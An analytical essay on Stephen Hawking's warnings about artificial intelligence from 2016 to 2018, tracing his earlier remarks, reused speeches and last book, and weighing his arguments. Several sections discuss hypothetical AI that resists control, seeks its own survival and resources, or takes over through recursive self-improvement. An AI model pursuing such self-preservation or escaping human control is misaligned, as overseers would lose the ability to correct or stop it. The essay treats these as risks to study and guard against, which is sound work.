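# Stephen Hawking's last warnings about artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2018

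## What had Hawking said about AI before 2016?

In his last years, the British cosmologist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was one of the best-known people warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Between June 2016 and his death on 14 March 2018, he spoke or wrote about its dangers on at least seven widely reported occasions. He repeated the case in a chapter of his last book, published that October. He had already made most of the argument in public over the previous two decades, mainly in 2014 and 2015, and the book reuses passages from those two years.

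Hawking's scientific reputation rests on black holes, which he showed in 1974 must give off radiation and slowly evaporate, but his fame had other causes as well. Shortly after his 21st birthday, doctors told him that he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, an incurable disease of the motor nerves, and probably two years to live. He lived another 55, held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge for thirty of them, wrote a popular book that sold over ten million copies (*A Brief History of Time*, 1988) and appeared in *The Simpsons* and *Star Trek*. The press reported his opinions on everything from health care to extraterrestrials as if he were "a rolling Delphic Oracle", in the words of his New York Times obituary, *Stephen Hawking Dies at 76; His Mind Roamed the Cosmos*. The way he spoke probably helped. After losing his voice in 1985, he composed his speech on a computer at fewer than 15 words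 a minute, so he kept his sentences short and direct, which made them easy to use in headlines.

None of this made Hawking an authority on AI, and physicists who had worked with him for decades said so. In their memoir *Stephen William Hawking*, Carr, Ellis and colleagues (2020) regret the "exaggerated attention" that his comments drew on topics where he had no special expertise, including intelligent machines. The remark seems to come from Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who helped to edit the memoir. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, quotes him using the same words to the BBC. Rees took the danger itself seriously, and signed an open letter on AI alongside Hawking in 2015. He objected to how much weight people gave to Hawking's name, which is a good reason to examine Hawking's reasoning separately.

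### Early remarks, 1996 and 2001

Hawking approached AI through evolution. His public lecture *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996) compared how fast genes and books accumulate information. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits over the several million years since humans split from the apes, or about one bit a year. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) New books in English added something like a hundred billion bits a year, though most of it was garbage. Written information was already growing much faster than human DNA was changing, and he expected beings that redesign themselves to come next, mainly genetically engineered humans. Unimproved people "won't be able to compete" with them, he said, and the improved ones would go on improving themselves "at an ever-increasing rate". Later in the lecture, he described machines as a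 form of life that could travel between the stars, design itself and eventually replace life based on DNA.

By 2001 Hawking was describing machines as a threat. The German magazine *Focus* asked him which was more likely to succeed mankind, intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super-race. He answered that changes to human genes take about 18 years to show their effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, so there was "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over. At that rate, computers double twelve times in 18 years and become about four thousand times more powerful. The weak point in his reasoning is that he gave no argument for why more speed and memory would lead to intelligence.

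The press garbled even this short answer. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, told British readers that Hawking wanted people to undergo genetic engineering so that computers would not overtake them. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, went back to Hawking for his original English wording, which had been translated into German and back. The urgent need he had described was for a direct connection between brain and computer.

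### Four statements, 2014 and 2015

Hawking wrote his first full statement on AI with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The Huffington Post ran the article in April 2014, and The Independent published the better-known version on 1 May. The four took their cue from *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas about highly intelligent machines, and argued that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history.

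Their reasoning starts from physics. No physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain, so nothing in principle rules out superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Few critics would dispute this step, the only one on which a cosmologist speaks with some authority. The next step came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine of superhuman ability could improve its own design, and that the improved machine could then do the same. This loop, in which an AI designs a better AI without human help, is usually called recursive self-improvement, and the very fast rise in ability that might result is called an intelligence explosion. Hawking and his three co-authors called such a transition "possible" but gave no probability or date.

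They then wrote that "one can imagine" such a machine outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people could not even understand, but they did not argue that any of this was likely. They next drew a more useful distinction between AI's short-term effects, which depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects, which depend on whether anyone can control it. Specialists call the long-term question of how people can keep a machine more capable than themselves doing what they want the control problem. The four wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. A danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future is called an existential risk.

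The article complained that the risks of AI were being neglected. Hawking and his co-authors asked whether, if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, we would just tell them to call when they got here and say we'd leave the lights on. They saw little serious research outside non-profit institutes, and named four, including the Future of Life Institute, founded that year, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They had an interest in the matter, since Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all advised CSER, according to the centre's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.

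Hawking's most famous sentence on AI came seven months later, at a product launch. On 2 December 2014, in London, the chipmaker Intel demonstrated a new communication system it had built for him. The software suggested his next word using a language model, a statistical model of which words tend to follow which, that the British smartphone keyboard maker SwiftKey had produced from his large body of writing. IBTimes UK's *Professor Stephen Hawking Launches New Speech System with Intel* reported that the system doubled his rate of speech. Predictive text is a basic form of AI, so when Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, asked about the upgrade, Hawking went on to talk about AI in general.

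The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* opened with Hawking's view that full AI, meaning AI that could match or surpass people, "could spell the end of the human race". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes him at greater length, and the longer wording is milder because he first said that the primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, and he put "I think" before the warning.

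He gave the BBC two reasons. A full AI could keep improving its own design without human help, "at an ever increasing rate", while people evolve so slowly that they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He had used both phrases in his 1996 lecture to describe engineered humans. In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, on the same day, he repeated his 2001 comparison of 18 years with 18 months almost word for word. He wrote 15 words a minute, so he had good reason to reuse sentences. But the reuse means that his warning of December 2014 applied an old argument about evolution to AI, and that neither his new speech system nor any recent result in AI research had prompted a new one.

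Hawking's argument also did not show that machines would harm people. It gave a reason to expect people to fall behind, because machines would change faster, but in the remarks the BBC printed he did not discuss what a machine would be trying to do. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", but granted that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us. David Dowe, an information-technology academic at Monash University, took the warning seriously and pointed out that it was not new. Dowe's *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* cites Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer who wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines would probably arrive suddenly, and that people should think hard about the dangers beforehand.

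Hawking made his third statement by signing an open letter on AI research. The letter followed a conference on the future of AI, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, whose scientific advisory board he sat on. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had backed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Its main request was for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This describes alignment, the match between the goals an AI pursues and what people want from it.

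Much of the field's leadership joined Hawking in signing the Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI. The letter is far milder than Hawking's BBC remarks. It refers to "pitfalls" but does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. LeCun, who became a prominent sceptic of existential risk from AI, could sign it without contradiction. The signatures are good evidence that experts wanted the research, but not that they shared Hawking's fears.

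Within days, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). In July, Hawking joined Musk and about a thousand AI and robotics researchers in signing a second open letter, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time.

The last of the four statements, made on the discussion site Reddit, was the most careful, as Hawking had more than two months to think about his answers. The archived session, Hawking's *Science AMA Series*, records that users began posting and voting on questions on 27 July 2015, Hawking picked the ones he felt able to answer, and the moderators posted his replies on 8 October. KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* reported over 9,000 questions and 11 answers.

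*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints Hawking's reply to a teacher of AI who complained about "The Terminator Conversation", the talk about evil robots that came up in every class. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people like him said. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he wrote. He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He gave the example of someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project, who would flood a valley with an anthill in it despite bearing the ants no ill will.

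This filled the gap in the BBC version, as Hawking explained in reply to a biologist's question. The biologist objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and that there is no reason to think a machine would want to reproduce or take over anything. Hawking conceded that an AI designed by people can in principle have any goals. He then borrowed an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A very intelligent machine is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is, if it survives and has more resources, so it will probably come to seek both, and people may lose the resources that it takes. This argument works without evolved instincts, but it assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently and that its designers have failed to make its goal include leaving people what they need. Most of the later dispute over Hawking's position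 is about those two assumptions.

He was also more cautious about timing. When a recent graduate asked whether he was worried about current systems or about a distant future, he said the future. He wrote that AI researchers disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, and he asked readers not to trust anyone who was sure that it would or would not happen in their lifetime. The year before, he had told the Financial Times of a danger in the "not-too-distant future", which is hard to reconcile with this unless he meant the phrase very loosely. Because the date was uncertain and working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades, he wanted that research to begin at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

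He told another questioner that the threshold to watch is the point at which an AI becomes better than people at designing AI. After that, an intelligence explosion might produce machines that exceed our intelligence by more than we exceed that of snails. Asked about jobs, he wrote that everyone could live in luxurious leisure if people shared the wealth that machines produce, but that most could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome.

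Griffin's article *Stephen Hawking* (2015) covered the answers in The Independent the afternoon they appeared. Its headline included the claim that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever" and mentioned the ants, but omitted the remark about competence.

### The position in early 2016

By the spring of 2016 Hawking's name had become closely associated with worry about AI. When Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took questions on Reddit that March, *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) carried a headline saying that he agreed with Musk and Hawking. The research they were asking for was still a small field of non-profit institutes and a few university groups. Musk's $10 million was a large sum for that field, whereas Google had paid £400 million for DeepMind alone in 2014.

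In the same month, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many experts had expected computers to need another decade to beat the best Go players.

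## What did he say in 2016 and 2017?

### June to December 2016

Three months after AlphaGo's victory, Larry King interviewed Hawking by video from the Canary Islands, where the Starmus science festival was celebrating Hawking's life and work. The Associated Press put the interview on a Saturday, probably 25 June 2016, though reports differ on the day. "Governments seem to be engaged in an AI arms race," Hawking said, and they seemed to give lower priority to uses that would help people directly, such as better medical screening. In July 2015, he had signed a letter on autonomous weapons that treated such a race as something governments could still prevent. He also told King that "a rogue AI could be difficult to stop" and that designers needed to build in safeguards.

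King also asked him about Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who predicts that people and thinking machines will merge within a few decades. Hawking found Kurzweil's views "too simplistic and too optimistic", in an answer that the technology news site GeekWire printed in full. He did not object to merging itself, and in 2001 he had called for a direct connection between brain and computer. He doubted that exponential growth would continue, because "something we don't predict will interrupt it", as had happened with similar forecasts before. He thought that once machines could evolve by themselves, nobody could predict whether they would share our goals.

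His remark about growth is awkward for his own case, because the comparison of 18 years with 18 months, which he had made in 2001 and again in 2014, works only if computers keep doubling in power. An interruption to that growth would hold back the machines Hawking feared as well as the ones Kurzweil hoped for.

When King asked Hawking that day to name the biggest problem facing humanity, Hawking chose air pollution and rising carbon dioxide emissions, not AI, according to the questions and answers in EcoWatch's *Stephen Hawking to Larry King*. King brought up greed and stupidity, reminding Hawking of what he had said in their previous interview, six years earlier. Hawking replied only that people had not become less greedy or less stupid since, but the Associated Press reported that he thought pollution, greed and stupidity were the greatest threats to Earth.

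On 19 October 2016 Hawking helped to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre that joins Cambridge with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. His speech, which the centre published as Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, is about 400 words long and is the neatest statement of his position from these two years. He began by joking that history is mostly the history of stupidity, so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and said that computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He said AI might help to undo the damage that industry had done to nature, and to end disease and poverty. The dangers he listed were autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", economic disruption and, at some later date, an AI with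 "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. He said that powerful AI would turn out to be the best thing that had ever happened to people, or else the worst, and that "we do not yet know which".

Most of this was familiar from 2014, but the phrase about a will of its own was new, and arguably a step back. On Reddit a year earlier, Hawking had explained how a machine could do great harm just by being good at a task people had set it. A machine with a will of its own sounds more like one that acquires purposes nobody gave it, which is a stronger claim, and he did not explain how that would happen. He used the phrase again in Beijing and Lisbon.

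Hawking concluded in Cambridge that people should do the research because nobody knew which way things would go. He was pleased that "someone was listening" to the call that he and others had made in 2014. He worried about machines that do their work too well, while the AI pioneer Maggie Boden, who also spoke at the launch, had nearly the opposite concern. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* quotes her as saying that AI's limitations present grave dangers if people use it uncritically.

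Six weeks later he wrote about AI as a cause of political anger. Britain had voted in June to leave the European Union, against his advice, and the United States had elected Donald Trump in November. On 1 December the Guardian published his response, *This is the most dangerous time for our planet* (Hawking, 2016). He described his life in Cambridge as a privileged bubble and took the two votes as a rejection of people like himself.

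Hawking discussed AI in half a sentence of the essay. He wrote that automation had already destroyed many factory jobs, and that AI would probably extend the losses "deep into the middle classes", leaving only "the most caring, creative or supervisory roles". He expected this to widen the inequality that internet companies were already increasing by letting a very small group make enormous profits while employing few people. Anyone with a phone could now see how the richest lived, he argued. Some of the poor would migrate in search of that life, and the strain on the countries they reached would increase support for populism. He thought all this was happening when people most needed to cooperate, because they had the technology to destroy the planet but had not yet developed a way to leave it.

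At this point Hawking listed the dangers as climate change, food production, overpopulation, the loss of other species, epidemic disease and the acidification of the oceans. He did not include AI, which he had brought up earlier in the argument as something that would make people less able to deal with these dangers. On Reddit in 2015 he had raised the question of who would own the machines, but he now proposed remedies: retraining, financial support for people while they retrain, more sharing of wealth, help for poorer countries and, from the elites, "a measure of humility".

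In *What Stephen Hawking gets right and wrong about ‘the most dangerous time’*, the technology entrepreneur and academic Vivek Wadhwa (2016) agreed that technology was the main culprit but dismissed Hawking's remedies as wishful thinking. Wadhwa expected politicians to go on dividing people and the technology industry to deny its responsibility, so he wrote that ordinary people had to learn about new technologies and use their power as customers. They could decline to buy chatbots, or leave Facebook until it stopped showing them fake news. He suggested judging each technology by whether it could benefit everyone equally, what its risks and rewards were, and whether it made people more autonomous or more dependent. This seems at least as optimistic as Hawking's plan, and it does little about jobs. A boycott may work against a product that people buy for themselves, but an office worker doesn't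 have that power over software that an employer buys.

Hawking and Wadhwa also expected different people to lose their jobs. Wadhwa's examples were taxi and truck drivers, delivery workers, burger cooks and supermarket cashiers, whereas Hawking pointed to the middle classes. Ten years later, some evidence supports Hawking. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that a study by two American labour-market groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

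It is much less certain that AI is the cause. The figure of 1.5 million depends on extending a pre-pandemic trend, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Comparing industries gives slightly stronger evidence. Where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings at entry level was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the missing jobs would be under 5% of the white-collar jobs the trend predicts, which is far from leaving only caring, creative and supervisory work.

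### March and April 2017

Hawking's next remarks came in an interview with The Times, published on 7 March 2017, the day after he received the Honorary Freedom of the City of London. He said that aggression had helped our ancestors to survive and that evolution had fixed it in our genes, but that technology had advanced so fast that aggression "may destroy us all by nuclear or biological war". *Without a 'world government' technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking* (Sulleyman, 2017) quotes the passage, which ends with a call to control the instinct through logic and reason. Hawking had argued in 2014 that people evolved too slowly to keep up with machines, and he now added that slow evolution had left them with dangerous instincts from a time when they could do less damage.

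The interview became famous for another remark, in which Hawking said that people had to spot "such threats" sooner and act "before they get out of control", as HuffPost UK quotes him. "This might mean some form of world government," he said, but he worried that such a government "might become a tyranny". He then said that he was an optimist and thought the human race would rise to the challenge.

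It is not clear which threats he meant, because his quoted words name only nuclear and biological war. HuffPost UK's paraphrase adds climate change and AI, and *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’* (Abramson, 2017) does much the same. Since two outlets summarised the interview this way, AI probably did come up. But The Christian Science Monitor's headline, *Stephen Hawking calls for ‘world government’ to stop a robot uprising*, goes well beyond the quotations. Hawking said that world government "might" be needed to deal with several dangers, and he raised the main objection to it himself.

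The Monitor asked several specialists about the proposal. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, agreed that much better global governance might be necessary. He thought people had already moved from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and had only "one more hop" to make, though not imminently. Amy Webb, who runs a forecasting firm, took the dangers of AI seriously but pointed out that countries could not agree even on climate change. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten rejected the premise because he saw no "sound basis in computer science" for expecting machine intelligence to accelerate suddenly. A hostile columnist in The Washington Times (2017) treated the proposal as typical of the political left.

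Hawking offered no solution to his worry about tyranny, and none of the Monitor's specialists addressed it, though it is the hardest part of the problem. To stop every country from building a dangerous machine, an authority would need the power to inspect and overrule all of them, which would make it very difficult to remove. Bostrom's history of ever larger political units makes a world government look more achievable, but gives no reason to think it would be a good one.

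His fullest speech on AI came on 27 April 2017, when he opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing by video. The South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking's question to China* (2017) describes an audience of thousands from the country's technology industry, which was then spending heavily to catch up with its Western rivals. A Chinese science outlet published the text in English and Chinese (Hawking, 2017). The speech is more than four times as long as the Cambridge one and repeats most of it.

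Hawking sorted the risks by when they would arise, as the 2014 article had done, but in more detail. One short-term question was how a self-driving car should choose, in an emergency, between a small risk of a major accident and a high risk of a minor one. He also asked whether countries should ban autonomous weapons, how they should define autonomy if they did, and who would be to blame when a weapon went wrong if they didn't. He mentioned job losses and the use of AI to analyse surveillance data as well. The long-term concern was that people might lose control of AI systems to a superintelligence that does not act as they wish.

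He then made his most technical claim of the two years, that existing tools for harnessing AI "are inadequate" to solve the control problem. He named reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and simple utility functions, formulas that score how good each outcome is. Hawking gave no reason, but the usual one is that both require designers to express what they want as a number. A very capable system may then raise that number in ways the designers never intended. This explanation describes the danger more precisely than the idea of a machine with a will of its own, which he mentioned in the same speech.

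Much of the text came from elsewhere. A long paragraph on the recent history of AI research follows the 2015 open letter almost word for word. Hawking also reused what Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, had told the BBC in 2014 in reply to Hawking's own warning. Hawking presented as his own Carpenter's point that nobody could know whether AI would help people, ignore them or destroy them. Carpenter had also been confident that people would stay in charge. Hawking attributed that view to "others" and wrote that he was "not so sure".

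One borrowed passage was out of date. Hawking told the Beijing conference that the European Parliament was considering rules for robots, including a kill switch and a legal status for the most advanced ones as "electronic persons", and that the proposal would go to the European Commission if members voted for it. The passage closely follows a January BBC story, *MEPs vote on robots' legal status*, and attributes to the Parliament's report a comment that a lawyer seems to have made about it. Parliament had already voted on 16 February, ten weeks before the conference, as DW's *Ethical standards for robotics* (2017) reported at the time. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* summarises the resolution, which asked the Commission to propose a law, consider a European agency for robotics and AI, and explore electronic personhood as a long-term option. That left the decision to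 the Commission, which, as the BBC had already explained, was not obliged to propose anything.

In English, Hawking said that perhaps "we should all stop for a moment" and focus research on AI's benefit to society as well as on its abilities. In the Chinese translation, scientific research should perhaps pause for a moment and move its focus from AI's abilities to its benefits. Chinese readers could therefore think he was suggesting a pause in research, which he was not.

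Afterwards he answered eight questions from Chinese entrepreneurs, scientists and members of the public. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in Chinese technology, said that restraining people is harder than restraining AI. He asked what could be done about large internet companies that profit from their users' data, and about small firms that cannot compete without such data. Hawking replied that, as he understood it, the large companies used the data only for statistics, but that any use of personal information should be banned. He suggested protecting everything on the internet with quantum cryptography, and added that the security services would object. His answer was generous to the large companies and did not address Lee's question about small firms.

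Fu Sheng, head of the software company Cheetah Mobile, asked whether the soul might be a quantum phenomenon. Hawking called the soul a Christian idea and said that computers' victories at chess and Go showed "no essential difference between the human brain and a computer". He noted that his colleague Roger Penrose disagreed. The games are weak evidence against Penrose, because his argument is about whether a computer can understand mathematics as people do, which a win at Go doesn't settle.

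The musician and investor Hu Haiquan asked the last question, which was whether anything other than an outside catastrophe, such as an asteroid, could make humanity extinct. Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water. He did not mention AI, although he had just spent most of a speech on its dangers.

### November 2017

In the autumn Hawking returned to AI, telling the magazine Wired that he feared it "may replace humans altogether". Other outlets began to report on the interview on 2 November. According to Brown's *Stephen Hawking Shares Elon Musk's Fears that A.I. May Replace Humans*, he reasoned that since people already design computer viruses, somebody will design an AI that improves and copies itself. He said this would be "a new form of life that outperforms humans".

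The idea of machines as a new form of life goes back to his 1996 lecture, but the comparison with viruses was new. It changes who is to blame, because the builders in his hydroelectric example mean no harm and fail to specify their goals properly, while people who write viruses usually intend them to spread. If the danger comes from the least responsible person with the necessary skill, careful work by everybody else will not remove it. Earlier that year Hawking had joined Musk and hundreds of researchers in endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for developing AI safely, but such guidelines are voluntary.

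Even so, he told Wired that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that work on AI had to move forward, with attention to its "very real dangers". Christian Today's *Stephen Hawking on aliens and artificial intelligence* conveys the second point only loosely. Galeon (2017) left it out and ran the sentence about the genie into the one about AI replacing humans, which makes Hawking sound more fatalistic than he was.

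He also told Wired that people needed to settle on other planets. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this with overcrowding on Earth, while Galeon presents it also as an escape from AI. Colonies might help people survive a war or an epidemic, but they would offer much less protection from a superintelligence, since Hawking had said in 1996 that machines would be better suited than people to travelling between the stars.

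A few days later, on 6 November, he gave his last major speech on the subject, again by video, at the opening of the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. Feedzai had invited him. The company sells AI for detecting fraud and was promoting a code of ethics for the industry. According to Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017), 15,000 people filled the arena.

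The most widely repeated line was that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilisation". In the report by the journalist Lucy Ingham, who heard the speech, that sentence begins "Unless we learn how to prepare for – and avoid – the potential risks". Shortly before it, Hawking had said that the arrival of effective AI might be the biggest event civilisation ever sees, or the worst, and had added "We just don't know", as Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*, also reports.

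He reused much of the Beijing text in Lisbon, including the passage on the European Parliament, which had voted almost nine months earlier. He made the sentence about an AI with a will of its own harsher by adding that it "could destroy us". But his recommendation was milder than in March, when he had wondered about a world government. He now asked for "best practice and effective management" in every area of AI development. Few people in a hall full of technology companies would have opposed that. He called himself an optimist who believed that AI could "work in harmony with us", provided that people identified the dangers and prepared for them well in advance.

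## Does the argument in his last book hold up?

### How the book was put together

Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, appeared on 16 October 2018, seven months after his death. Its ninth chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, is his longest text on AI. In 2022 the publisher reissued it with his chapter on alien life, in a paperback that has the same title as the AI chapter.

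Hawking had the idea for the book and began it in 2017, according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking's Children and Colleagues Discuss Physicist's Final Book, Legacy* and Gulf Times' *Hawking's final book offers brief answers to big questions*. It is less clear how far he got. Kip Thorne, a physicist and old friend, writes in the introduction that Hawking was still working on the answers when he died. But The Independent reported that the book was "being discussed" at the time and that his estate then decided to go ahead. The publisher was then planning four questions, and the finished book has ten. The publisher's note in Hawking (2018) credits his colleagues, family and estate with helping to complete it from his "enormous personal archive" of speeches, interviews and essays.

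The reviewer in Physics World (*Stephen Hawking's final book*) could not tell the book's old sentences from its new ones. Most of the important sentences in the AI chapter are old, and come from the 2014 article Hawking wrote with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (*Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*), the Reddit answers that Tegmark reprinted, Hawking's speech at the Leverhulme Centre, and his Beijing speech (Hawking, 2017).

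| Earlier text | Wording then | Wording in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Article, 2014 | "One can imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets" | The same |
| Reddit answers, 2015 | "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" | The same |
| Leverhulme speech, 2016 | "mostly the history of stupidity" | The same |
| Beijing speech, 2017 | "you are the pioneers" | "we are the pioneers" |

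The chapter also has passages on online shopping, digital doubles and brain implants that don't come from any of these four texts, but those passages add little to the argument about AI's dangers.

Much of that case began with other people. The 2014 article is the source of the argument from physics, the reference to I. J. Good, the message from the aliens and the distinction between who controls AI and whether anyone can. Hawking wrote that article with three co-authors, whom the chapter does not mention, and nobody outside the group can say who first wrote which sentence. The chapter's account of recent AI research comes from the 2015 open letter, by way of the Beijing speech.

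A small change in wording reverses the meaning of the original. In 2014 the four wrote that AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", but in the chapter AI may automate our jobs "to bring both great prosperity and equality". Hawking had warned of growing inequality on Reddit and in the Guardian, so this would be a striking change of mind. It could equally be an editor's mistake, and nothing in the book shows which it was. The chapter is therefore good evidence of what Hawking was content to say between 2014 and 2017, but not of any new thinking in his last months.

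Thorne lists AI among four subjects on which Hawking's answers "cannot possibly be rooted solidly in his science", though he admires them. Hawking's case therefore has to rest on its reasoning, which has four steps. First, computers can in principle match and exceed human intelligence. Second, an AI better than people at designing AI could improve itself very quickly. Third, a highly capable machine with goals unlike ours would be dangerous even if it were not hostile to us. Fourth, people, who evolve slowly, could not keep up.

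### Worms, brains and computers

In Cambridge, Hawking had only said that he saw no deep difference between what brains and computers can achieve. In the chapter, he argues for this from the earthworm, whose brain works in much the same way as a computer. Evolution implies that there is "no qualitative difference" between the worm's brain and a human one, he says, so computers can in principle do what human brains do. He also gave this argument in a question-and-answer session at Imperial College London. The blog post *Stephan Hawking Talking About AI* (2024) describes the argument as seeming right at first but less so on reflection.

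The doubt is reasonable. Evolution moves in small steps, but these can add up to a difference in kind, as they did when single cells without nerves evolved into animals with brains.

Hawking doesn't need the worm example, though, because the argument from physics in the 2014 article leads to the same conclusion. He puts it more simply in Chapter 7 of the book, where he argues that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers "act in an intelligent way". The word "act" is useful because it leaves open whether such a computer would be conscious.

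Roger Penrose, who worked with Hawking on the origin of the universe, disagrees with him about brains and computers. He starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, a statement that the rules cannot prove but that is true as long as they are consistent. Penrose argues that if a mathematician's reasoning were nothing more than such a set of rules, the mathematician could still see that the statement was true, and would then know something the rules cannot prove. He concludes that no computer can reproduce mathematical insight, and he hopes a future theory of quantum effects in the brain will explain that insight.

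The philosopher David Chalmers shows in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* where many arguments of this kind fail. The mathematician has to see that the rules are consistent before seeing that the statement is true. Rules that captured all of human reasoning might be as complicated as the brain itself, and we have no reason to think we could check that they are consistent. Chalmers finds Penrose more cautious than earlier writers, so this objection alone does not settle the dispute.

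But Hawking's warning could hold even if he is wrong in this dispute, because it is about what machines might do. A machine that beats financial markets or designs weapons is no safer because it lacks insight. And if brains do rely on some undiscovered physics, engineers may one day build machines that use it too.

The main weakness of this step is that it shows only what is possible in principle. Hawking also needed a date to make AI a pressing concern, because something possible in principle can remain out of reach for centuries. He knew this from space travel. In chapter 8 he calls interstellar travel "utterly impractical" with current technology, although no law of physics forbids it, and guesses that people will have visited some nearby stars in 500 years.

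### Two dates in one book

Two of the book's predictions are hard to reconcile. In Chapter 9, Hawking writes that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, as Moore's Law describes, they will probably become more intelligent than people "at some point in the next hundred years". In Chapter 7, he predicts that complexity will increase rapidly in both biology and electronics, but adds that "Not much of this will happen in the next hundred years", which is the longest period for which he thinks anyone can make reliable predictions.

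The second passage is twenty years older than the book. Hawking used almost the same words in *Science in the Next Millennium*, a lecture he gave to President Clinton and his guests on the evening of 6 March 1998, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President at Millennium Lecture Series* (1998). Somebody revised the passage for the book, where it says that Moore's Law "has already begun to slow". But the forecast stayed, and so did the remark that computers "show no sign of intelligence". Two chapters later, the book cites a computer's victory at Go as a sign of what is to come.

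It seems likely that nobody compared the chapters, though a generous reader could reconcile the two dates by supposing that machines will overtake people near the end of the hundred years and that most of the change will come afterwards.

The date in chapter 9 is also less well supported than it looks. A century of doubling every eighteen months is about 67 doublings, which would make computers roughly a hundred billion billion times more powerful, enough to exceed almost any estimate of the brain's computing power. But the calculation assumes that growth will continue, which chapter 7 says it cannot do indefinitely. It also assumes, as his 2001 remarks did, that more computing power brings intelligence. His advice on Reddit to distrust anyone who was sure about the date was better than either forecast.

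### Would AI improve itself?

Because the machines would be improving their own designs, an intelligence explosion would depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier, not on Moore's Law. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns would fit into two years. If each later one instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries come first, five redesigns would take about thirteen years. Hawking gave no reason to expect the first pattern, so his argument supports only what he wrote, that we "may" face an explosion.

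Hawking himself had raised an objection when he told Larry King, in remarks printed in GeekWire, that something would interrupt exponential growth. That is compatible with his warning only if the interruption comes after machines have passed us. In chapter 7 he writes that rapid improvement will "probably continue until computers have a similar complexity to the human brain", but he doesn't explain why growth should last that long.

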